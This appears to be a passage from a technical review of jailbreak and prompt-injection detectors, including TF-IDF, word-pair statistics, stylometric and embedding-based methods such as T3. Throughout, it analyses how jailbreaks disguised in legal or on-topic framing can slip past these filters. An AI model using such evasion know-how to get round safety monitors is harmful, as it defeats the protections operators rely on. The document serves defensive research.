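The result may not apply well to legal framing, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues studied only suffixes that an algorithm had optimised and attached to the end of a request. Such suffixes tend to contain a long run of text where the model's predictions are unusually uncertain, even if a person can read it easily. A request written as a lease clause doesn't need such a run. The letting agent's lawyer puts the cleaning method itself into numbered obligations, so there is no change in style for a detector to find. An attacker who pasted a blunt question under a page of boilerplate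 would create such a change, but a harm classifier would have a fair chance of catching the question anyway.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) looks for changes in style directly. Its detector is for documents into which an attacker has inserted instructions, such as an email that an AI assistant reads for its user. Such a document has two authors, so the detector compares the style of successive windows of text to find where the second author begins. When it was added to a set of 26 pattern-matching detectors, the combination made no errors on a synthetic benchmark. The detector ignores texts of fewer than 100 tokens, which include many chat prompts, because estimates of style are unstable on short samples. A larger problem is that a jailbreak usually has one author, who can keep the style constant throughout.

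Checking a text segment by segment can miss an instruction spread over several segments, because each one may contain too little to flag. *PromptLocate* (2025), which also deals with inserted instructions, therefore searches groups of segments together. A request spread over the clauses of a lease would be even harder to detect, since there is no clean document around it for comparison.

Harmless prompts also change register often. A tenant might paste two pages of a lease and ask underneath, in lowercase, whether the landlord can charge for the carpet. A paralegal might put a client's angry email above a draft reply. Both prompts have an obvious break between two authors' writing, and a detector sensitive enough to find a well-hidden request would probably flag them first.

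## Domain vocabulary: do these words belong together?

Unlike perplexity, which depends on word order, a vocabulary detector mostly ignores order and checks which words appear in the same prompt. When a lecture on Jupiter's moons turns to carpet cleaning, the token loss jumps only briefly, but the prompt contains "Jupiter", "orbit", "wool" and "stain", and few other prompts contain all four. A detector that uses counts of how often words appear together could flag this combination wherever in the prompt the topic changes.

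### Scoring words and pairs of words

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word a high weight if it is common in one text and rare in others. A simple version is:

TF-IDF = tf × ln(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the prompt, N is the number of prompts in the reference set, and df is the number of those prompts that contain the word. If "carpet" occurs four times in the lecture and appears in 1% of reference prompts, its weight is 4 × ln(100), or about 18.4. "The" might occur 20 times, but if 95% of reference prompts contain it, its weight is only about 1.0. The prompt becomes a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, which a program can compare with other lists or pass to a classifier.

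These weights pick out a prompt's distinctive words without showing whether the words belong together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does measure that:

PMI(x, y) = log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

The fraction divides the share of prompts that contain both words by the share that would contain both if the words were unrelated. Church and Hanks (1990) brought the measure to the study of word pairs in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means they appear together less often.

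Suppose two terms each appear in 1% of prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of prompts. If they actually appear together in 0.002%, the score is log₂(0.2), or about −2.3.

A detector can score a whole prompt by averaging the scores of all its word pairs. Say the Jupiter lecture contains 20 different words about astronomy and 10 about carpets. They form 435 pairs, 235 within one subject and 200 across the two. If pairs within a subject score 3 and the others score −2.3, the lecture averages about 0.6, while a prompt on a single subject averages 3. The lawyer's version of the carpet question would also score close to 3, since words about tenants, cleaning and carpets often appear together.

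A detector could use the lowest-scoring pair instead of the average, but almost any long prompt has an odd pair somewhere. If 1% of the pairs in ordinary prose scored below −2, and the pairs were independent, about 99% of prompts with 435 pairs would contain at least one such pair.

Reliable negative scores also require a lot of data. In a million prompts, the two terms above should appear together 100 times by chance, so 20 times is clearly low. In a reference set of 40,000, about the size that Ganguly and colleagues used, they should appear together four times, and unrelated words would do so once or never in about 9% of cases. A pair that never appears together has a score of minus infinity. Many language-processing systems avoid these problems by replacing every negative score with zero. That works for finding related words, but it discards the negative scores that a mismatch detector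 needs.

### Lawyers whose work mixes subjects

Legitimate legal work often produces low-scoring word pairs. The table uses a hypothetical reference set of a million prompts in which each word appears in 1% of prompts, so each pair would be expected to appear together in 100 prompts by chance.

| Pair | Prompts with both | PMI | Who might write it honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenant, carpet | 800 | 3.0 | A letting agent |
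| Jupiter, carpet | 20 | −2.3 | Someone writing a comic lecture |
| solvent, indemnity | 20 | −2.3 | An environmental lawyer selling a contaminated site |
| enzyme, carpet | 25 | −2.0 | A patent lawyer describing a cleaning product |
| crowbar, mitigation | 50 | −1.0 | A criminal lawyer preparing for sentencing |

The environmental lawyer's pair gets the same score as the one from the Jupiter lecture. Patent lawyers have a particular problem because inventions must be new, and many combine things that people had not combined before. Criminal lawyers write about weapons and drugs alongside pleas and evidence, so their prompts may set off a harm classifier as well.

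A reference set of lawyers' prompts would make these pairs look normal, but such prompts are hard to collect. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) point out that real questions about legality often involve sensitive topics, such as distributing dangerous goods, and that privacy and security concerns usually rule out training on them. A legal reference set would also make jailbreaks with a legal framing look more normal.

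### A word-count classifier trained on attacks

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines TF-IDF with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each TF-IDF value by a learned weight and adds up the results. The software first lowercases the prompt, turns emoji into words, removes punctuation, numbers and very common words, and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. The classifier then labels the prompt as benign, a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and blocks it unless the label is benign.

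Rao and colleagues' model is a harm classifier, since most of its training data is labelled attacks. The full collection has 18,701 jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections and 10,136 benign prompts. They kept more than 2,000 of these for testing. Because the classifier adds up separate contributions, it cannot learn that two ordinary words are odd together unless they are part of a short phrase that has its own weight.

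On the held-out prompts, the classifier reached 93.4% accuracy and 96.5% specificity. Rao and colleagues treat "benign" as the positive class, so specificity here is the share of attacks blocked, rather than the usual share of benign prompts let through. The classifier let through 87.0% of benign prompts, a false-alarm rate of about 13%. The published rates imply that it blocked about 92 of some 710 benign prompts. In their discussion, Rao and colleagues mistakenly cite the 96.5% as evidence that false alarms are rare.

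The pipeline results show how much a detector adds to other checks, which is rarely measured. A database of known attacks and a pair of classifiers for toxicity and jailbreaks together blocked 737 of 1,456 attacks. Adding the TF-IDF classifier raised the total to 1,405 (96.5%), so it caught 668 of the 719 attacks (93%) that the other checks had missed. The other checks apparently added nothing to the TF-IDF classifier, which also blocks 96.5% of attacks on its own.

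Rao and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded against the full pipeline, but this is weak evidence that the detector works. Even without the TF-IDF classifier, only 15 of the 719 attacks that reached the target model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, succeeded. At that rate, only about one of the 51 attacks that got past all three checks would have succeeded.

The 93% may not carry over to attacks from new sources. The held-out prompts came from the same collections as the training data, so a classifier can do well by recognising the style of each collection. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect with 18 collections of attacks and benign prompts. A classifier had an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from collections it was trained on, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. On one collection, accuracy fell from 94.5%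 to 69.1%. Fomin's classifiers used a model's activations instead of word counts, but word counts probably reveal a prompt's source at least as easily.

Known jailbreaks also have a distinctive vocabulary, but looking for it wouldn't help catch those hidden in legal framing. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) lists the most common keywords in a collection of jailbreak prompts, including the names of a chatbot and its developer, "ethical", "guidelines", "character" and "profanity". People use such words when they argue with a model about its rules or ask it to play a role, but a request written as a lease clause doesn't need any of them.

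*CoCoTen* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025) comes closer to scoring pairs of words. Its method records which words in each prompt occur near each other, usually within a five-word window. It compresses these records into a short list of numbers and labels the prompt based on the labelled prompts with the most similar numbers. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

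Counting word pairs, as CoCoTen does, helped only when labels were scarce. With labels for 20% of the prompts, CoCoTen scored 0.69 to 0.91 on four datasets, and TF-IDF with a support vector machine scored 0.79 to 0.90. With labels for 0.5%, CoCoTen scored 0.65 to 0.83 and the TF-IDF version only 0.32 to 0.34. The three jailbreaks CoCoTen ranked as most extreme in one dataset all told the model to adopt a persona or scenario, a familiar and conspicuous kind of attack. CoCoTen builds its records from jailbreaks and benign prompts together, so these results don't show how well word pairs would work with a purely benign reference set.

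### Tone and relevance in a clinical simulator

A detector can also score a prompt's tone and relevance directly. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students interview simulated patients. In this setting, a jailbreak is any attempt to steer the model into unsafe, inappropriate or off-task behaviour, which is much broader than a request for forbidden content.

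Six people rated 2,302 student messages on four scales: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. The ethics scale, for example, had five levels from "dangerous" to "safe". The researchers trained a small language model to predict the average rating on each scale. A second classifier then used the four predicted scores to classify each message.

The version that did best on new data used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On 281 messages from 11 unseen conversations, its accuracy was 90.0%. It caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks (82.0%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 other messages (7.7%), so about a quarter of its flags were false. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the predicted ratings with the human ones, the random forest caught 55 of the 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 14 other messages. Better predictions would help,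 but even people find some jailbreaks acceptable on all four scales.

The test also favours the detector, because Nguyen and colleagues define a jailbreak partly as a loss of professionalism and relevance, the same qualities the detector measures. A disguise that preserves both would be harder to catch, as the detector's errors show. It passed some students' polite requests for answers they were supposed to work out themselves, because the requests were professional and medically relevant. It also missed an instruction to listen to a patient's forehead, which makes no clinical sense but uses the ordinary words of an examination.

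The detector flagged a harmless message in which a student told the patient that they had a good legal case, offered to recommend a lawyer, and then returned to the examination. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scoring each part of a message separately so that one stray remark does not dominate the result. That might prevent this kind of false alarm, but it wouldn't help with a polite request that stays on topic.

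### An export-control assistant

In the published study closest to a legal setting, Rzepka and colleagues examined an assistant that answers questions about Japan's export-control rules, such as where the regulations cover laser oscillators. They wanted a cheap way to reject unrelated questions before paying to run a large language model.

Two detectors use 86 on-topic questions written by an expert who handles such inquiries from academic researchers. One averages the embeddings of those questions and refuses any prompt whose embedding is not similar enough to the average. The other is a support vector machine trained on those questions and 86 others from a Japanese safety test. Both use an embedding model's representation of meaning, so they can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original.

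Rzepka and colleagues then added random export-control terms to unrelated questions, some of them dangerous, to see whether the vocabulary would get them accepted. Using the strongest of five embedding models, the supervised classifier refused 98% of 336 test questions with one added term and 51% with five. The average-embedding check refused at least 98.5% throughout. Rzepka and colleagues suggest that random terms make a question less focused and move it away from the tight cluster of real export-control questions.

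The result depends heavily on the embedding model. With each of the other four models, the average-embedding check did worse than the supervised classifier, and with five added terms it refused only 9% to 58% of the questions. The strong model also took about ten times as long to run as one of the smaller ones.

Neither detector has a false-alarm rate, because all 86 genuine questions went into building them. An overly strict check would do just as well on these tests, since every test question was one it should refuse. Rzepka and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the two groups of training questions, so the check probably doesn't refuse everything. It could still refuse many genuine questions that differ from the original 86.

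The added terms also had no sensible connection to the questions. Rzepka and colleagues did not test a harmful request written in natural export-control language, which would be the real equivalent of a legal framing. An exporter trying to follow the rules and a buyer trying to get around them might both ask which lasers need a licence.

### Narrow assistants and general chatbots

An assistant with a narrow job has reason to refuse a prompt simply because it is off-topic. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained detectors to judge whether a user's prompt is relevant to the system prompt that defines the assistant's job. They used only machine-generated examples, so an operator can build a detector before the assistant has any users. Although the examples dealt with relevance rather than harm, the better of the two models at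 catching harmful prompts flagged 99% of those in HarmBench, a public collection, and 86% of those in a collection written for a local context.

These rates are high because the assistants are narrow. Chua and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a randomly chosen specialised assistant, so nearly every prompt was off-topic, whatever it asked for. A request for a soup recipe would usually have been off-topic too. A healthcare-policy assistant can reasonably refuse both, but a general chatbot that refused the recipe would be raising a false alarm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" means little when the system prompt lets users chat about anything.

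Users of a general chatbot ask for sonnets about tax law and bedtime stories about databases, so almost any mixture of subjects is legitimate. Out-of-context framing is therefore easiest to reject in an assistant that would reject the same framing even around an innocent request.

Legal framing is harder to detect, even in some narrow assistants. A cooking assistant can refuse a lease clause because it has nothing to do with cooking, but a law firm's assistant has to accept leases, indemnities and questions about crimes. Its reference set would be full of such text, so a jailbreak with legal framing would look more normal there than in other assistants.

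A request that keeps the expected tone and vocabulary scores as relevant, whatever it asks for. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models acting as narrow assistants recognise such requests. The researchers set up 21 assistants and asked them 3,351 harmless multiple-choice questions outside their scope. A language model then rewrote each question to look as though it belonged to the assistant's subject, without changing what it asked.

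| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test measures their own refusals rather than a separate detector's. But for one assistant that schedules medical appointments, Lei and colleagues also plotted the questions' embeddings. Rewording a set of mathematics questions moved the centre of their embeddings toward the centre of the genuine scheduling questions. A detector that compares a prompt with the average on-topic embedding would therefore be less likely to reject the reworded questions.

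The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 show that a model that works out what the user is asking can still recognize a reworded question as off-topic. A detector that counts words is much less likely to, because most of the words come from the framing.

The same weakness appears when a vocabulary detector classifies answers instead of prompts. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a TF-IDF detector meant to recognise the outputs of successful jailbreaks, and found that it had largely learned to recognise instructional style. The detector misclassified refusals that contained structured explanations and lists, and missed harmful answers that lacked phrases typical of step-by-step instructions.

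Stripping away the framing before judging the request can help. Lei and colleagues told models to reduce each question to its shortest form and then respond to that. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, refused 75.1% of reworded questions, up from 27.8%, but its acceptance of genuine on-topic questions fell from 95.1% to 90.8%. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 19.5% of reworded questions, up only slightly from 18.2%.

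## Meaning: how far is a prompt from typical use?

The export-control check used embeddings to recognise questions about a single subject. *Trust The Typical* makes the strongest published case for applying the idea to a general chatbot, by describing safe use as a whole and flagging whatever lies outside it. Its detector, T3, extends a method from *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) for spotting unusual images.

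### Distance from the average prompt

The case for T3 starts from Ganguly and colleagues' argument that safe prompts occupy a concentrated region of embedding space and harmful ones tend to fall outside it. They examined the claim about safe prompts using 1,024-number embeddings of 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions. Most of the prompts lay at about the same distance from the average embedding, forming a hollow shell around it.

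Almost any large collection of text might form such a shell. If the 1,024 numbers varied independently, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squared distance from the centre would be a sum of 1,024 terms that each average 1. High and low terms would mostly cancel out, so about 90% of prompts would lie between 31 and 33 units from the centre. A collection of jailbreaks could form a shell too, so the detector works only if the two shells are in different places.

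How different they look depends on how the detector measures distance. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how much benign prompts vary in each direction:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new prompt's embedding, μ is the average benign embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the embedding varies among benign prompts and which numbers vary together.

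Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, which vary independently and average 0 among benign prompts. The first has a standard deviation of 3, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. Prompts at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 3/3 = 1 and 3/0.5 = 6, so only the prompt at (0, 3) looks unusual.

Ganguly and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance 0.944. But toxic text is full of insults and slurs, which make it easy to recognise. With a more varied reference set, Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on six benchmarks of toxic text. On six benchmarks of harmful requests, it scored between 0.22 and 0.54 and was below chance on five of them.

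On those five, a harmful request was usually closer to the benign pattern than another benign prompt was, probably because benign collections are varied, with long passages, lists and code, while the harmful requests are mostly short, grammatical sentences.

### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 examines a prompt's nearest neighbours instead of its distance from a single average. It first embeds the prompt with three public models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1. An oddity that is faint in one embedding may be clearer in another.

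For each embedding, T3 draws a ball around each reference prompt, extending to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, where k is fixed. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, extending to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch. T3 then calculates four numbers.

| Measure | Ball around | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Each reference prompt | 1 if the new prompt is inside at least one ball, otherwise 0 |
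| Density | Each reference prompt | Number of balls containing the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The new prompt | Share of reference prompts inside the ball |
| Coverage | The new prompt | 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside the ball, otherwise 0 |

The balls are smaller around prompts on common subjects. If the reference set contains thousands of recipes, a new recipe must lie very close to one of them to fall inside its ball. The balls around a handful of leases are large, so another lease would probably fall inside several. A few genuine examples of legal drafting might therefore be enough to make a legal framing look typical, at least as measured by precision.

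Three embeddings with four measures each give 12 numbers per prompt. Ganguly and colleagues split the reference set in half, treat one half as new prompts and fit a statistical model to the resulting numbers. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping bell curves. The other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the benign points. A new prompt gets a high anomaly score if its 12 numbers are unlikely under the fitted model. None of these steps uses text labelled harmful.

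The reference set may still contain toxic content. The paper's main text describes about 40,000 prompts drawn equally from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are collections of instructions or conversations. The appendix lists a fourth source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, with an equal share. Ganguly and colleagues warn that the "safe" half of hh-rlhf contains extensive toxic content, including lists of profanities.

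T3 needs few reference prompts and runs quickly. Its AUROC levelled off at about 0.9 with 1,000 prompts, which a single company could collect. On one NVIDIA H200 processor, T3 checked a batch of eight texts in 69 milliseconds, while Llama Guard took 677. T3 can also check an answer as the model generates it.

### The headline results

On six benchmarks of toxic and hateful text, the one-class version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. The abstract of *Trust The Typical* claims false-positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety models. On the OffensEval benchmark, for example, T3's rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a harm classifier that Ganguly and colleagues call the best baseline.

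In the paper's own results, Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, was a better baseline than DuoGuard. Perspective had a rate of 51.7% on OffensEval. On another benchmark, the rates were 3.5% for T3, 10.7% for Perspective and 61.7% for DuoGuard, so T3's advantage is a factor of about 3 over Perspective, compared with about 18 over DuoGuard.

It is also doubtful that these numbers are false-alarm rates. Ganguly and colleagues define them as the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published figures look like shares of the harmful prompts. One test, with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, gave a rate of 0.2217, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Another, with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, gave 0.0435, or 2 out of 46.

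The figures therefore appear to be the share of attacks T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe prompts, a common convention in anomaly detection research. On this reading, T3 missed 2% of OffensEval and caught 98%. The advertised reduction in false alarms would be a reduction in missed attacks, with false alarms held at 5%. The detection rates below use this reading.

### Plain requests presented as jailbreaks

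T3 did much worse on the six benchmarks that Ganguly and colleagues describe as adversarial and jailbreaking attacks. The table shows the AUROC range for T3's two versions and the best AUROC among the harm classifiers tested.

| Benchmark | T3, AUROC | T3, detection at 5% false alarms | Best harm classifier, AUROC | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 83–84% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
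| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 46–55% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 33–42% | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 32–41% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 12–22% | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 12–19% | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Both versions of T3 beat every harm classifier on AdvBench, and one of them also did on JailbreakBench. On the other four benchmarks, the best harm classifier ranked prompts more accurately than either version. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 caught only two to four times as many attacks as random flagging would.

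Most of these prompts aren't disguised. Fomin classifies AdvBench as direct harmful requests and HarmBench as harmful requests, some with added context. MaliciousInstruct, BeaverTails and XSTest also consist mainly of plain instructions and questions. JailbreakBench's main list has 100 plain requests, but T3's published percentages fit a set of 293 prompts, so the test may have included rewritten attacks. Ganguly and colleagues don't say whether it did.

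We therefore learn little from these benchmarks about how useful a second detector would be. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, LlamaGuard flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts. If LlamaGuard ran first, few requests like those in AdvBench would reach T3, so T3's best result in the table would hardly matter.

### Two tests with disguised prompts

WildGuardMix, a public collection of plain and adversarial prompts, includes many that use elaborate framing. On the hand-labelled part, T3 had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 and caught 62% to 63% of the prompts counted as attacks. No other method in the comparison did better.

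But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as an attack if it was either harmful or adversarial in style. T3 therefore got credit for flagging harmless questions in elaborate framing, which an operator would call false alarms. The published score doesn't separate these from harmful prompts, so it may mainly show that T3 can recognise elaborate framing.

The second test used HILL, a method that rewrites harmful requests as questions from someone who wants to learn. Ganguly and colleagues chose it because the rewritten requests look like ordinary educational questions. They fitted T3 to 1,250 prompts from Dolly and tested it on 250 other Dolly prompts and 46 HILL attacks. The AUROC was 0.98, and T3 caught 44 of the 46 attacks.

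That is the best evidence in the paper that T3 can detect a coherent disguise, although with so few attacks the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that T3 detects HILL prompts because they express harmful intent in atypical ways. But HILL prompts share a style and a source, and the benign prompts all came from Dolly, so T3 may have detected the style of the questions rather than their purpose.

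A fairer comparison would use chemistry questions from real students, written in the same style. For legal framing, it would use leases and client briefs written by real lawyers. T3 might pass such a test, but no published result shows that it would.

### Scores that depend on other prompts

The way T3 calculates recall and coverage also makes attacks easier to detect in benchmarks than in live traffic. Suppose the reference prompt nearest to an attack is 0.4 away. In a benchmark with hundreds of similar attacks, the attack's fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch may be 0.2 away. With k = 5, the attack's ball has a radius of 0.2 and contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0. If the same attack arrives among unrelated users' questions, its fifth-nearest neighbour might be 0.7 away. The ball then contains at least one reference prompt, and coverage rises to 1.

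Much of T3's performance comes from these two measures, recall and coverage. Across four tests on toxic and unsafe text, the full detector missed 0.1% to 1.6% of harmful prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measures, it missed 21% to 35%. The reduced version needs no other test prompts, so its results may better indicate how T3 would handle one prompt at a time.

Batch size also matters. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a benign prompt's expected recall is k/n, where n is the number of prompts in the batch. With k = 5, this is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 and about 16% in a batch of 32. A model fitted to one batch size could therefore misclassify prompts in batches of another size. Ganguly's team used batches of 32 when they built T3 into software for running language models, but they measured only speed there. An operator could instead compare each prompt with a fixed pool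 of past traffic, though an attack would then have mostly benign neighbours.

The paper's mathematical guarantees apply to averages over whole collections of prompts. For example, if a tenth of harmful prompts lie outside the region that safe prompts occupy, average precision falls from 1 to 0.9 as the reference set grows. That drop is enough to show that two large collections differ, but it is much less useful for judging a single prompt, because precision is still 1 for nine in ten harmful prompts.

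Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024), in *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, describe a similar problem with earlier typicality tests, which worked when anomalies came in groups but were ineffective on individual data points. T3 is more elaborate, but its recall and coverage still depend partly on a group.

### Must an attack be unusual?

T3 assumes that a jailbreak must depart from ordinary language. This is plausible for garbled tokens, but much less so for an appeal to authority, which can use sentences that an honest professional might write. T3's results on plain harmful questions also show that a prompt can be dangerous without being unusual.

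The overlap between attacks and benign prompts sets a limit on every detector. Let P be the distribution of attacks and Q the distribution of benign prompts. If a detector flags every prompt in some set A, its detection rate is P(A), the probability that an attack falls in A, and its false-alarm rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference that any choice of A can produce:

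TV(P, Q) = max over A of [ P(A) − Q(A) ]

The detector's set A is one of those choices, so the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance. The distance is 0 if attacks and benign prompts have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate cannot exceed 31%.

In the invented example below, an assistant receives four kinds of prompt, and the detector can tell only which kind a prompt is.

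| Kind of prompt | Share of attacks | Share of benign prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 10% | 40% | −30 points |
| Standard contract wording | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Contract wording with technical questions | 30% | 14% | +16 points |
| Contract wording on an unrelated subject | 15% | 1% | +14 points |

The best detector flags the last two kinds of prompt, which are more common among attacks than among benign prompts. It catches 45% of attacks and flags 15% of benign prompts, and the 30-point difference is the total variation distance. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would flag just the last kind and catch 15% of attacks, well below the 31% limit. Nearly half the attacks use standard contract wording, and flagging prompts with that wording would not increase the difference between the two rates.

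The same limit applies to AUROC, which can be at most 0.5 + d − d²/2 when the total variation distance is d, or about 0.76 when d is 0.3. Converting text into embeddings cannot increase the distance and may reduce it, because two different prompts can have nearly the same embedding. A better detector can get closer to the limit, but exceeding it requires information outside the prompt, such as proof that the user is a lawyer.

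In one of Ganguly and colleagues' tests, the safe and harmful examples overlapped almost completely. The test used hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people compared two answers from an AI system and marked the one they preferred. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The two groups' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. T3 and all the other methods had an AUROC of about 0.5.

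Ganguly and colleagues attribute this failure to the toxic content in the "safe" half and conclude that T3 depends on a well-chosen reference set. Careful selection helps only if honest users' prompts differ from the attacks. If a law firm removed leases from its reference set to catch attacks written as leases, the detector would also flag its own lawyers' prompts about leases.

Detection results can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small. T3 caught 96% of HILL attacks at about 5% false alarms, so the distance between those attacks and Dolly prompts is probably about 0.9 or more. The distance between HILL attacks and real students' questions could be much smaller. Nobody appears to have estimated the distance between legal framings and honest legal work. For a second detector, the estimate should include only the attacks that pass the first filter.

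### When a detector recognises the dataset

Fomin also investigated why a classifier did worse on datasets left out of its training. The study's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injected instructions, attempts to extract passwords, and benign prompts. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier can label prompts from those 11 correctly just by identifying which dataset they come from.

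The main classifier was a linear one trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training data includes other prompts from every dataset, and 0.912 on datasets left out of its training data. Across four models from three families, the gap between these two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The average hides large differences between datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when Fomin left each out, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts and 42.8% of HarmBench's. For one dataset of instructions hidden in software tools' responses, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. A good average on known datasets would not have revealed either failure.

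False alarms also changed, especially on professional writing. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails from a benign dataset of Enron business emails when its training data included other emails from that dataset, but 17.4% when Fomin left the dataset out. It flagged only 0.4% of Dolly's prompts when Fomin left Dolly out. The training data also contained attacks written as emails, so the classifier may have associated the email format with attacks. A classifier could wrongly flag lawyers' prompts for the same reason if most of the legal text in its training set came from attackers.

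To find out what the classifiers were using, Fomin first trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept.

Fomin then checked whether the malicious-prompt classifier relied on features that work only for particular datasets. For each feature, he compared its weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

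retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / w

A feature that keeps at least half its weight whichever dataset is left out probably reflects something common to many attacks. Fomin calls the others shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 in Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend on the cut-off. For Llama, the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. One feature seemed to separate malicious from benign prompts well, but lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

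Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the activation directions that best identified them, but none closed the gap. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 points on another, probably because some of the directions also carry information about attacks.

The drop on unseen datasets is well established, but how much of it comes from recognising datasets is less certain. Deleting all the shortcuts that Fomin identified changed average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for them, so he doesn't claim that they cause the drop. The study uses fixed collections of attacks and doesn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

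### What the source of the prompts means for T3

T3 can't make exactly the same mistake, because it never learns that a certain dataset is malicious. But it does learn what its reference collections look like, and in most of its tests the safe prompts come from those collections and the harmful ones from elsewhere. A detector that flagged everything from an unfamiliar source would score very well on such tests without recognising harm.

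Some of T3's best results fit this explanation. It had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But the safe prompts were general instructions, not harmless questions about code or human resources, so T3 may have detected the subject rather than the harm. On a set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the AUROC of the one-class version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, again without safe prompts from the same source. These steady scores could mean that T3 detects harm in any language, or that it picks up features of the benchmark.

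Fomin found that text embeddings are more alike within a dataset (average similarity 0.635) than between datasets (0.545), so embeddings carry some information about a prompt's source. That doesn't prove that T3 relies on this information, because he tested supervised classifiers, mostly on activations, and did not test T3.

An unfamiliar source is not enough to make a prompt look anomalous. BeaverTails and XSTest also came from outside the reference collections, yet T3 caught no more than 22% of either. T3 may respond to a mix of subject, style, source and harm that varies by benchmark.

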